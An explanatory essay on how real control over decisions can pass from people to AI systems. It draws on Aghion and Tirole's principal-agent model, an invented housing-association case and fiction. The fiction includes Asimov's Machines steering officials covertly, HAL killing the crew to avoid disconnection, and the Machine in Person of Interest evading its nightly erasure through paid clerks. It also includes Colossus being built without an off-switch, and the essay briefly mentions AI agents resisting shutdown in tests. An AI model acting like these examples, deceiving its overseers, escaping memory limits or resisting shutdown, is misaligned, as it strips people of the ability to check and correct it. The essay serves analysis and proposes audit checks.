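# How control between people and AI systems can reverse when the AI holds the memory and the goals

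## What does it mean for an AI system to direct a person?

In a reversal of control, people keep the recognised right to decide over an AI system, but the system in effect determines what they do. Normally, a person gives the system a task, knows enough about the situation to judge the result, and can switch the system off. This can reverse gradually as people change jobs and forget why they once chose something, while a system that keeps records continues to work towards a fixed goal. After some years, the staff may be doing what the system's plan requires and approving it as their own decision.

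### Principals, agents and two kinds of authority

In economics and law, an agent is a party that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller or directors do for shareholders. The term "AI agent" is narrower and means an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as a program that reads invoices, queries a supplier and places an order.

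A mandate is a revocable authorisation that fixes what an agent may do and for whom. In the theoretical work *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes the mandate from ownership. The owner runs the system and can shut it down, while the principal holds the mandate and can withdraw it. These can be different parties, as when a vendor operates an AI agent for a customer. If the customer withdraws the mandate, the agent loses its authority to act for that customer, though the software may keep running. The right to withdraw is of doubtful value to a customer who has nobody else to do the work.

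*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she refrains if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because she would probably pick something worse. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. The paper presents a formal model of this for human organisations, where the subordinate's private interests include perks and career prospects. An AI agent has no career, but the argument still applies as long as the option it ranks highest can differ from the one its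 principal would have chosen.

### Three tests

Saying that control has reversed requires a definition of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on the loss of control seldom define it. They propose that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and no honest player controls a lottery, because they cannot reliably win. To achieve a goal, a person or group needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and helpers whose goals align with their own.

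Three questions about any pairing of people and an AI system follow fairly directly:

- Who set the goal? People pass the goal test if those now responsible chose the goal that the system pursues, or at least know what it is and could change it.
- Who knows the situation? People pass the knowledge test if they can tell a bad proposal from a good one without relying on the system's own account.
- Who can stop or replace whom? People pass the replacement test if they could do without the system at a price they would really pay, and if the system's output does not settle which of them stays.

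Failing one test is common and mostly harmless. A driver who follows satellite navigation through an unfamiliar town fails the knowledge test, but she chose the destination and can ignore the directions. The trustees of an old charity work towards a goal that its dead founder set. A hospital cannot do without electricity, but the grid does not direct the surgeons, because it has no goal for them to serve. Control reverses only when people serve a goal they did not choose, lack knowledge that the system holds, and cannot do without the system.

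Control comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues argue that it is relative to who holds it and at what level, so a group can lose control over a lower-level matter and keep it over a higher one. A landlord's board might have no real say over which roof gets repaired and still set the rents as it likes.

### Memory and volition without consciousness

A language model, the kind of program behind most current AI agents, works on a limited amount of text at a time. When a session ends, its contents are unavailable to later sessions unless something outside the model keeps a record. Persistent memory means records that the system keeps and consults across sessions, such as a folder of notes or a database of past jobs. The term does not imply that the system remembers as a person does. Persistent memory matters because one party can look up the shared history while the other cannot, or can do so only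 slowly and badly. This imbalance is known as memory power asymmetry.

"Volition" also has a minimal meaning here, a standing goal that keeps guiding a system's actions without new instructions. A thermostat is the simplest example. Ferreira traces the idea to Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who treated goal-directedness as a structure in which a system detects the gap between its present state and a target and acts to close it. AI agents go well beyond the thermostat because they can work out intermediate goals that lead to the original one.

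Ferreira reserves the term "proactive agency" for systems that weigh what they observe against standing commitments and start something new without an instruction at the time. He considers most current systems still largely reactive, meaning that they start work when a request, a schedule or some other event triggers them. The distinction probably matters less for control than it seems to, because a system that runs on a timer every night at two also needs no new instruction, and the person who set the timer may have left.

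Neither notion requires consciousness. Chin and colleagues count anything that can set goals, including a company, as a possible holder of control, and they treat AI systems the same way if their behaviour is goal-directed enough. People say that a company wants profit without supposing that it feels anything. The three tests concern who can change what happens, so their results don't depend on whether the system is conscious.

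### An invented example: five years of repairs

The following case is invented, and the people in it pass all three tests in the first year. A housing association owns 1,400 flats in thirty-two blocks. In year one its board of nine volunteers buys an AI agent to plan repairs and gives it a written goal to keep the homes safe and dry at the lowest cost over thirty years. The agent reads inspection reports and complaints, ranks the jobs, books contractors and orders anything under £5,000 by itself. The board votes on the yearly plan and on every larger job. The maintenance manager, who has been there for nineteen years, rejects about one proposal in six, often for reasons that aren't in any database. For instance, she knows that the damp in one block comes from a blocked culvert next door and will return after any replastering. If the system broke down, she would go back to her spreadsheets.

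Before she retires in year two, she enters everything she can remember into the system's records, including the culvert. Her successor is competent, and the summaries he reads are accurate. He can check any item in the plan by sending a surveyor out for half a day. He checks a few dozen of the nine hundred, and they hold up. By winter he strikes out perhaps one in a hundred, because he has no independent grounds for striking out more. Nobody has hidden anything from him, but the people now fail the knowledge test.

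By the end of year four, all nine board members who wrote the goal have left. Their replacements care more about worn-out kitchens than about the state of the roofs in thirty years' time. They have never discussed the thirty-year horizon, which is in a set-up document that nobody has needed to open. The AI agent long ago turned that horizon into working rules, such as putting a roof with eight years left ahead of any kitchen. When the board asks for kitchens, the agent replies, correctly, that doing them now would delay four roofs and add £600,000 to costs over thirty years. The members take this as a fact about their buildings, but it also depends on the choice of horizon, which they could change. With a ten-year horizon, the kitchens would have come first. The members vote for the roofs and so fail the goal test, even though people wrote the goal.

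The result of the replacement test changes last. With so little left to plan, the association has let one surveyor's post lapse, and the other surveyor now makes visits that the AI agent schedules each morning. The agent also scores completed work. Based on those scores, the board drops a contractor in year five and decides not to renew the surveyor's contract. The board may still cancel the software at thirty days' notice, but it renews after the manager reports that rebuilding the records and hiring planners would take eighteen months, with a winter of roof repairs in the middle.

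At its last meeting of year five, the board approves the repair plan, as it has every year. The board still has all its formal authority, but real authority over repairs lies with the AI agent, whose plan determines where the staff go each morning and, to a fair extent, which of them have a job. Nobody broke a rule, and most of the steps were sensible on their own. The flats may well be drier than before, since control can reverse whether or not the work is good. The weakness shows when circumstances change. If the council decided to demolish half the blocks in twelve years' time, nobody at the association would know how much of the plan depended on those blocks standing for thirty years.

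A human manager who stayed long enough could end up in the same position. But human managers retire, as this one did, and then someone else has to learn the job.

### Force, faults and owners

Most writing about AI and power concerns takeover. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows that literature in taking power to mean, roughly, whatever is useful for many different purposes, such as money or control of key technologies. He asks whether people would lose out if AI systems acquired a great deal of it. Chin and colleagues summarise three ways he thinks this might happen: AI systems might actively exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they value, or come to play the key part in determining humanity's future. The third is closest to reversal, but the housing association's repair planner has acquired nothing of general use and could not resist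 a shutdown. The board could stop it with an order but does not give one, whereas such an order would fail after a seizure of power.

Reversal also differs from malfunction. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy, and AI agents that accidentally shut down Amazon cloud systems they were working on. In such cases the system departs from what its operator wanted, and the operator generally finds out. The repair planner, by contrast, always does what its specification requires. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, such as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Reversal is narrower than what they call loss of control, because in a reversal the system in effect exercises the control that people have lost.

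It is harder to distinguish direction by an AI system from domination by its owner. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent that could take power from people. She argues that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently cannot do. When agency seems to pass to machines, she argues, it is more accurate to say that it passes to the people who design and control them. That is often right, and the three tests help to check whether it is, because they can be applied to those people too. If the vendor had tuned the repair planner to favour contractors in which it held shares, the vendor would have set the goal, would know about it and could change it. It would then be controlling the association through the software. In the case as described, however, the vendor has never heard of the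 thirty-year horizon and knows nothing about the culvert, and no person passes all three tests. Real cases will often be mixed, since owners do build their own goals into the systems they sell.

Margaryan herself warns that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them, which would reduce their autonomy. A tool does not have to be an agent in her demanding sense for people to depend on it in this way, or for control to reverse.

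### Wiener and Turing

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used slavery to describe the difficulty. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that a slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent, to be helpful, but also subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He conjectured, without naming an example, that many a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must have "dominated the actions of his master rather than obeyed his wishes".

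Wiener also argued that machines may work so fast that they finish a task long before anyone understands how they did it, so criticism comes too late to matter. A working off-switch does not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about his body's position. The owner of an automated bottle factory may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

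Speed is still a concern. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman, raises the prospect that companies run by AI systems, and perhaps militaries and governments too, could operate much faster than those run by people. But the housing association example suggests that speed is not essential. Its planner could take a week over every decision and the outcome would be much the same, because the board lacks the history.

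Arthur Samuel, the American computer scientist who wrote IBM's checkers-playing program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Wiener had already rejected this argument. Checkers machines that learned from past games could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, so in his view they escaped the programmer's fully effective control. Samuel may well be right that machines have no will, but that would change little here, because his subsidiary intentions are enough for volition in the thin sense. The rule about roofs and kitchens is one of them, and tracing it to a human source doesn't help a board that has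 forgotten the source.

Some nine years before Wiener, Alan Turing had gone further, with less argument. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk of about 1951 for a BBC radio discussion programme, he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. They also would not die, which is the one advantage the repair planner has over everyone who has worked with it. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He did not explain how control would pass, and instead referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In another broadcast, in May 1951, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that the human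 species should feel humbled even so. Readers still disagree about how far he was joking.

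## How has fiction imagined the reversal?

Samuel Butler, the novelist to whom Turing referred his listeners, described how control would pass to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was published on 13 June 1863 as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed "Cellarius". In the letter, people lose control by looking after their machines too well. Later writers imagined other ways this could happen. They tried out many safeguards, including a repair department, a built-in law against harm, an off-switch and a nightly erasure of memory, and a few of the safeguards work.

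### Needing the machine

Butler applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to steam engines. He proposed that all machinery descends from the lever, and that people keep and improve the machines most useful to them, much as natural selection shapes animals. People also keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would one day be to machines what intellect has been to people. Because the machines would still need people to build, fuel and repair them, he expected the machines to treat people much as people treat horses and dogs. He thought people would probably be better off as a result.

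Butler's argument does not require a machine to know or want anything. In 1863 people hold all the knowledge and choose what every engine is for, but they are losing the ability to do without engines. Butler proposes destroying every machine at once, and writes that if people find this impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". That conclusion is premature, because dependence alone fails only the replacement test, and Butler does not yet explain how people would come to serve a goal other than their own.

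Butler, in a later preface to *Erewhon*, recalled that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the finished book, published in 1872, he accounts for the goal better than he had in the letter. The Erewhonians have banned advanced machinery, and the narrator gets into trouble for carrying a pocket watch. He translates the treatise behind the ban, "The Book of the Machines", in which a learned professor argues that machines "serve that they may rule". The professor says they reward people who improve them and ruin people who neglect them or make do with inferior ones. In literal terms, this is competition between people. A mill owner who refuses the better loom loses his trade to one who buys it, so looms keep improving whether or not anyone wants them to, and the looms need no desires of their own. That pressure acts partly like a standing goal, and no single person can change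 it.

The Erewhonians carried out most of the remedy proposed in the letter. They destroyed all machinery invented in the previous 271 years and banned new inventions. They settled on that figure after bargaining, partly over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used. The civil war that followed killed about half the population. The ban still holds centuries later, making it the most completely successful safeguard in these works, but also one of the most destructive. Another Erewhonian author had argued that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade extends the digger's forearm, but he lost the argument. Butler doesn't say which of the two he believes, though in the preface to the second edition he denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin.

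Unlike Butler's people, those in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) no longer understand the machine they depend on. Almost everyone lives alone in an identical underground room, where the Machine supplies air, food, light, music and conversation at the press of a button. The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion, and the better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's. This is the housing association's problem on a planetary scale, and it results only from specialisation and the passing of time. Forster gives no sign that the Machine understands itself either.

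People then give up the means of finding things out for themselves. The authorities abolish respirators, without which no one can visit the surface. The lecturers who speak on the earth and the sea complain at first, then discover that audiences like a lecture compiled from other lectures just as much. One of them cries "Beware of first-hand ideas!" and recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries. Only Kuno, the son of another lecturer, Vashti, checks for himself. He reasons that the workmen who built the city must have needed ventilation shafts, paces the railway tunnels until he finds one, and climbs out. When his mother objects that this is impossible according to the official manual, the Book of the Machine, he replies, "Well, the Book's wrong, for I have been out on my feet."

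The story leaves unclear who holds the goal. Kuno complains that the Machine proceeds, "but not to our goal". The Central Committee announces each new development, but Forster's narrator denies that it causes any of them and attributes them instead to a pressure of unknown origin. One component, the Mending Apparatus, does have volition in the thin sense, since it behaves like a thermostat with a much longer reach. When Kuno breaks through to the surface and air escapes through the hole, the Apparatus closes the gap and sends out long white worm-like devices, apparently without an order from any official. They drag him back down, along with brushwood, ferns and anything else they can move.

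The people's safeguard is the complaints procedure. When Vashti's music develops a gasping noise, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. The committee also refuses to tell her whether others have complained, so she can't find out whether the fault is local or part of something larger. After a while she hears the gasp as part of the tune. Others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. When the beds stop appearing, the committee finally admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending.

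By the time the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France, it is too late to learn. Communications fail, then light and air, and the underground population dies, though Kuno says that he has met people living on the surface. The story is rather thin as an account of machines directing people, since the Machine makes hardly any decisions that anyone could dispute. It describes how an institution loses knowledge, and then the means of noticing the loss, better than most later fiction does.

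### Overseers who cannot check

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They forbid every risky activity and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. People fully understand what is happening but cannot stop it, and even the robots' inventor cannot change the directive because he shielded it against human tampering.

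Isaac Asimov's overseers have the opposite trouble, because they can't tell whether anything is wrong. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), takes place in 2052, when four giant computers, the Machines, plan the economy of Earth's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator and the highest official on Earth, has noticed some small errors, which matter because the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes. The world has 20,000 tons too much steel, a Mexican canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine has fallen short, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid men off. Waste in the Eastern Region has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover in the Machines' first years to a little under a tenth of one per cent.

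Byerley first asks the manufacturer's director of research to inspect the Machines. The director says that no human could, because a team of mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and repeated the step about ten times. Byerley then gives the steel problem back to a Machine, together with its original answer and what actually happened, and asks it to explain the difference. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He next asks whether someone could be feeding it false data. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, explains that a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with its other data, such as a July average of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. To deceive it, a saboteur would have to invent a whole set of consistent falsehoods.

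The only explanation left is that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley finds that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are behind most of the errors. Five directors of World Steel belong to it, as do the canal's engineer and the owner of a bankrupt iodine works. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the society.

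Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, says that disobeying the Machines would not work. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's directions, the Machine uses that as data for the next problem. It can estimate how far he will stray and in which direction, and adjust its next answer so that he ends up doing what it intended. Suppose a plant needs 90 tons of ore and its manager always orders a tenth less than he is told to. The Machine tells him to order 100 tons, so he feels independent but still orders the 90 that the plant needs. A human veto doesn't protect people if the system can predict how they will use it.

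Calvin thinks the Machines made the errors on purpose. The First Law forbids all robots in Asimov's stories to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Because the Machines serve everyone at once, she reasons that for them the law protects humanity as a whole. Nothing would hurt humanity more than losing the Machines, so they ease their enemies out of positions of influence as gently as possible. The owner of the iodine works went bankrupt because the Machine permitted a more efficient rival in the same city and did not warn him to modernise. He now works for the rival at lower pay.

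The case of the canal engineer Francisco Villafranca is the most instructive of these. After a cave-in, his superiors ran his original data through the Machine again and got a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca protested that he had faithfully followed the Machine's first answer. They offered him a subordinate post and he quit. On Calvin's theory he was very likely telling the truth, but his only evidence was his memory, and his superiors relied on the Machine to settle a dispute about its own earlier answer. A securely stored printout of that answer might have saved him.

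The officials around Byerley are relaxed about this. The head of the Eastern Region describes his job as largely a sinecure. Lincoln Ngoma, in the Tropics, says of his Machine, "We could do without it, if we had to." That is exactly what the replacement test checks, but he has never tried doing without it. Mackenzie points out that the cotton trade still needs human buyers, who pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, listen to it crackle and touch it with their tongues. They cannot say how they reach their verdict. The Machines lack this knowledge, just as the records lacked the retired manager's knowledge of the culvert until she typed it in. But the buyers' knowledge only helps the Machines to plan, and doesn't give anyone a way to check the plan.

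The people in the story wrote the goal, the First Law, but they still fail the goal test because only the Machines decide what counts as harm. Calvin suggests that the best future for humanity might be agrarian, wholly urban, or a caste society, and that the Machines would steer towards it without saying so, since people would resist. She finds this rather wonderful. Byerley is horrified and rightly objects that she is guessing, which she admits. The evidence would fit ordinary malfunction, or the sabotage Byerley suspected, about as well, and under her theory every mistake the Machines make becomes proof of their wisdom. Asimov seems to want readers to believe her, but an official with only that evidence should not. Calvin also thinks that Byerley, who was supposed to be the highest human check on the Machines, was himself a robot.

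In Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), officials try to keep information from the computer that governs them. The novel grew out of a 1956 magazine story, and Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin counts it as one of Dick's two worst science fiction novels, according to Fantasy Literature's review *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick*. After an atomic war, seventy nations have handed their affairs to the computer, Vulcan 3, and an organisation called Unity carries out its decisions. By 2029 a movement known as the Healers wants to destroy Vulcan 3. Jason Dill, the head of Unity, controls what information reaches the computer and has kept back everything about the Healers. He does so on the advice of Vulcan 2, the obsolete predecessor he still consults in private, which fears what the newer machine would do to protect itself.

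This is one of the few safeguards in these works that gives people an information advantage over the machine. It fails because Vulcan 3 infers from the gaps in its data that someone is withholding something, builds flying devices to find out what, and uses them to kill. Mackenzie's remark about the temperature in Iowa applies to omissions as well as lies, because both must be consistent with everything else the machine has been told. Dill's policy also harms the human side, since his own regional directors cannot get answers to their questions and suspect one another while the computer arms itself.

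Dick then reveals that Vulcan 2 started the Healers' movement because Vulcan 3 had replaced it. Dill thought he had an impartial adviser and the Healers thought they were fighting for human freedom, but both were serving the older computer's interest. The people win by storming Vulcan 3's fortress. Fantasy Literature's reviewer finds the ending a little rushed, and Sutin considers it an anticlimax. Dick gives little reason why force succeeds when every subtler method had failed.

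### Giving up the switch, or keeping it

The owners of machines hardly appear in these stories, but a character in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) mentions them in a single remark. She explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. Humanity has since guarded against this by banning machines that imitate the human mind and training people to do the calculating, and the ban holds in the novel. This account is close to Margaryan's view that the power a machine appears to have belongs to whoever controls it.

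In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the builders of a computer that controls the nuclear missiles of a future North American state deliberately remove its off-switch. They reason that a person who could override Colossus might panic, take a bribe, or give in to threats, and that an enemy who knew this would have an incentive to try bribery or threats. Everyone with the authority to object agrees to the plan. Charles Forbin and his team seal the machine inside a mountain, where no one can reach it, and the president hands over control of the missiles.

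Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and the governments restore the link. From then on Colossus gives orders. It keeps Forbin under constant observation, so he persuades it that he has a mistress and needs privacy with her, and uses that time to exchange messages with his colleagues. They plan to disarm the warheads secretly during routine servicing, but Colossus finds out.

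*Colossus* is a story of takeover rather than reversal in the sense used here, because everyone in it knows who is in charge. People obey the machine because it controls the missiles. People chose its goal of preventing war, and Forbin understands it better than anyone alive. But he gave up the ability to intervene at the outset, while he still trusted the machine, and his understanding doesn't help him afterwards. Jones's dilemma would remain in a more realistic plot, since the wrong person could seize any control that lets the right person stop a system. A designer who worries only about that risk will end up with something like Colossus, sealed in a mountain where no one can stop it.

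In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the crew can still reach the machine. HAL 9000, the computer that runs their spacecraft, knows the purpose of the flight to Jupiter, which is to follow up a radio signal sent by an alien object on the Moon. Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts who are awake, do not. HAL knows more than they do only because officials on Earth told HAL the purpose and withheld it from them for security reasons, not because it has outgrown human understanding or outlasted human memory.

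The crew have two safeguards. An identical computer on Earth processes the same data as HAL, and the crew can disconnect HAL. When HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail, the astronauts test the part and find nothing wrong, and mission control reports that the twin computer's results also contradict HAL's prediction. The independent check has caught the mistake, but HAL blames the discrepancy on human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, out of range of HAL's microphones, to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole and the three hibernating crew members and locks Bowman out of the ship.

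The second safeguard is that a person can disconnect HAL by hand. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock, enters the room that houses HAL's memory, and unscrews the modules one at a time, while HAL pleads with him and then regresses to a song from its earliest training. A recorded message then tells Bowman what the mission is for. Disconnecting HAL works because its memory sits in a single room that a man with a simple tool can get into, and because the ship can fly on without HAL's higher functions. It almost fails because HAL could watch the crew planning it. The film never explains HAL's behaviour. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, the cause is a conflict between HAL's duty to report accurately and its orders to conceal. If that is right, both goals came from HAL's superiors, and HAL never acquired one of its own.

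### Hired hands and a nightly erasure

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins in a burger restaurant, where software takes over the manager's job and tells the staff what to do through headsets, one small step at a time. Restaurant chains then link their systems, so a worker fired from one for poor performance cannot find a job at another. The owners hold the goal and could switch the software off, but the staff cannot. Software runs some real workplaces in much the same way, though less completely.

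Memory matters most in the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016). Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the Machine, a system that reads surveillance feeds and predicts acts of terrorism for the government. Finch fears what both the government and the Machine might become, so he limits what each gets. Officials receive only a person's social security number, without explanation. The Machine loses its memories every midnight, so it starts each day with its instructions intact but no history of its own.

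In the second season of *Person of Interest*, Finch looks for a businessman named Ernest Thornhill and discovers that the Machine, the AI Finch built, invented him. Thornhill's company employs clerks who spend their days typing pages of seemingly meaningless code into computers. The pages are the Machine's memory. Finch designed the Machine to erase itself at midnight, so it prints out its memory beforehand and has the clerks type it back in. The clerks don't know what the pages are for.

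Finch could not have found a fault in his safeguard by testing it, because the deletion ran on time every night. But he wanted a system without a past, and deletion achieves that only if no copy exists elsewhere. The Machine had a copy on paper, outside the system he had designed, and paid clerks to type it back in. Each part of the arrangement was ordinary, since companies have owners whom the staff never meet and clerks who type in things they do not understand. Written rules on what real AI systems may record and keep face the same difficulty, because a limit on the software does not by itself limit the people around it.

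The clerks also show how little a system needs to direct people. They have never heard of the Machine, so they neither trust nor fear it, and they are free to resign. If one of them did, the company would presumably advertise for a replacement. Finch still holds the formal authority of a designer, and the series treats the Machine's goal, protecting people, as one that he gave it and would still endorse. He fails only because he does not know one fact, and his whole scheme of control depended on it.

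### What invented cases can show

A safeguard that works for decades makes a poor story, so the number of failures in these works can't be treated as a failure rate. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, more usefully reads Asimov's stories as thought experiments that follow a design through to its consequences, and asks whether rules like Asimov's could control real machines. He also quotes Asimov's admission that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to supply the conflicts that new stories required. Because Asimov was looking for places where his rules failed, his stories can help reveal weaknesses in a design, but they are poor evidence of how often those weaknesses would matter.

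Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four recurring pairs of hopes and fears. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's humanity, ease with obsolescence, gratification with alienation from other people, and dominance with uprising. In each pair, control decides whether the hope or the fear comes true. Cave and Dihal warn that these expectations may have little to do with the actual technology but can still influence how people develop and regulate it. *Colossus* fits under uprising. A reversal of control fits none of the four pairs very well, since the people in it may be comfortable and busy and may not know that anything has happened. This may be one reason public argument about AI so often focuses on rebellion.

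The machines in these works also have suspiciously human motives. Vulcan 2 resents its successor, and HAL says that it is afraid. One way to allow for this is to remove the motive and see whether the mechanism still works. Dick's plot mostly fails, because without Vulcan 2's jealousy there is no Healers' movement. Forster's complaints procedure still works, because no machine in it wants anything, and so does Butler's competition between owners. Asimov's allowance for disobedience needs only a target and a record of how people have departed from past advice. Any program that tunes its recommendations to reach a result could learn to do the same without representing anyone as disobedient. *Person of Interest* is harder to place, because inventing an employer to defeat one's own erasure takes a great deal of planning and some reason to want a past. A much more mundane version needs neither,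 since staff could save a system's notes and paste them back in the next morning because the work goes faster that way.

Real organisations can test for the mechanisms that survive this treatment. An auditor can trace a complaint to see whether it reaches anyone outside the department it concerns. A company can store each recommendation where the system cannot alter it and compare the copy with what the system later reports having advised, which is what Villafranca needed. A manager who suspects that a system has learned to discount her corrections can vary them at random for a month and see whether its advice changes. Testers can withhold a fact, as Dill did, and see whether the system infers it. Someone who relies on deletion can search for copies in places it does not cover.

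Fiction is a worse guide to what usually happens. Apart from Butler's engines and the clerks' dull office, the machines tend to be unique and very capable, and their owners are either absent or soon helpless. Real systems have competitors, make visible mistakes and belong to companies with interests of their own. They can also cause a reversal without being brilliant. Clarke observed in 1993 that ordinary data-processing systems were already so much a part of organisations' operations that they limited the ability of staff to query a machine's conclusions. Billing software put some clerks in roughly Byerley's position.

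Another reason for caution is that these stories have influenced the technology itself. Clarke mentions that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov when he was young. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of text, including a good deal of science fiction and even more discussion of it. If an AI agent in a test resists a shutdown in words that resemble HAL's, it may have worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, or it may be continuing a familiar plot. The consequences could be equally bad, but an experimenter has to tell the two apart to know what the agent would do in a setting unlike the stories, such as an office.

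## How does the party with the information come to decide?

A manager who approves nearly everything her subordinates propose may be careless, or she may be making the best use of her time. Aghion and Tirole worked out when the second is true. In their model, the principal (here, the manager) needs effort to become informed, so how much she really decides depends on how much she chooses to find out.

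### The cost of finding out

The model concerns one decision among three or more projects, which look alike to both parties at the start. The principal's best project would bring her a profit B, and it may or may not be the agent's favourite. At least one project would be so bad for each party that neither would pick blindly. If they choose no project, both get zero.

Each party can investigate, and an investigation reveals either every project's payoffs or nothing. The principal chooses her probability of success, E, and the agent succeeds with probability e. Reaching E takes the principal effort g(E), and each further increase in E takes more effort than the last. The agent then makes a proposal, and the principal decides.

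If her own investigation succeeded, she picks her best project and gets B, whatever the agent proposed. If hers failed and the agent's succeeded, the agent proposes its favourite, which yields her a share α of her best payoff, or αB. She does best to approve it, because rejecting it would bring her nothing and choosing for herself could land her with the very bad project. If both investigations failed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

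EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

To find the best E, suppose she raises it slightly. A successful investigation brings her B, but without it she would have got eαB on average, so she gains only the difference, (1 − αe)B. She should keep raising E until a little more of it costs exactly as much as it brings:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here g′(E) is the rate at which the cost rises with E. She has less reason to look when the agent is better informed or when its favourite option suits her better.

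Suppose B = 1 and inquiry costs 2E², so that g′(E) = 4E. A principal without an AI system has e = 0. She solves 1 = 4E, which gives E = 0.25 and a payoff of 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. She then acquires a system that always knows every payoff (e = 1) but whose favourite option gives her only half of what her own best would (α = 0.5). Now 0.5 = 4E, so E falls to 0.125 and the system's proposal stands in 87.5 per cent of cases. Her payoff, after subtracting the cost of inquiry, rises from 0.125 to about 0.53.

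| | Chance that she finds out (E) | AI's proposal stands | Her payoff | Her payoff if she gives up the right to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 25% | – | 0.125 | – |
| AI system, α = 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| AI system, α = 0.9 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 0.901 | 0.900 |

The principal gains while directing less, and nobody has deceived her. The last column is perhaps the most worrying. If she gives up the right to overrule, the system carries out its favourite and she gets α. At α = 0.9 her formal authority is worth only about a thousandth of B to her, so she would trade it for almost any saving in paperwork, and she would be right to as long as α stays at 0.9.

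### Why people look even less in practice

Aghion and Tirole extend the model to several situations that lower E further, most of them familiar to anyone who supervises AI agents. Suppose one principal oversees ten agents, each with α = 0.5, and her cost depends on her total effort. With the same cost function, she divides the effort she would have spent on one agent among all ten, so E falls to 0.0125 for each. She then approves nearly 99 per cent of their proposals without knowing whether she could have done better.

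Adding overseers can reduce the chance that any of them knows the payoffs. If nine co-owners share the profit equally and each pays for their own investigation, each has only a ninth of a sole owner's incentive to investigate and hopes that somebody else will. With the cost function used above, each learns the payoffs in about 1.3 per cent of cases. At least one of them knows the payoffs in 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for a sole owner. Aghion and Tirole note that the result can reverse if the cost of investigating rises steeply enough with thoroughness, because nine cursory investigations then cost much less than one thorough one.

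Urgency also makes the principal stop investigating earlier, because each week of investigation uses up part of the useful life of a project that will soon be obsolete. If α is high enough, she approves the project without investigating. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to accept it.

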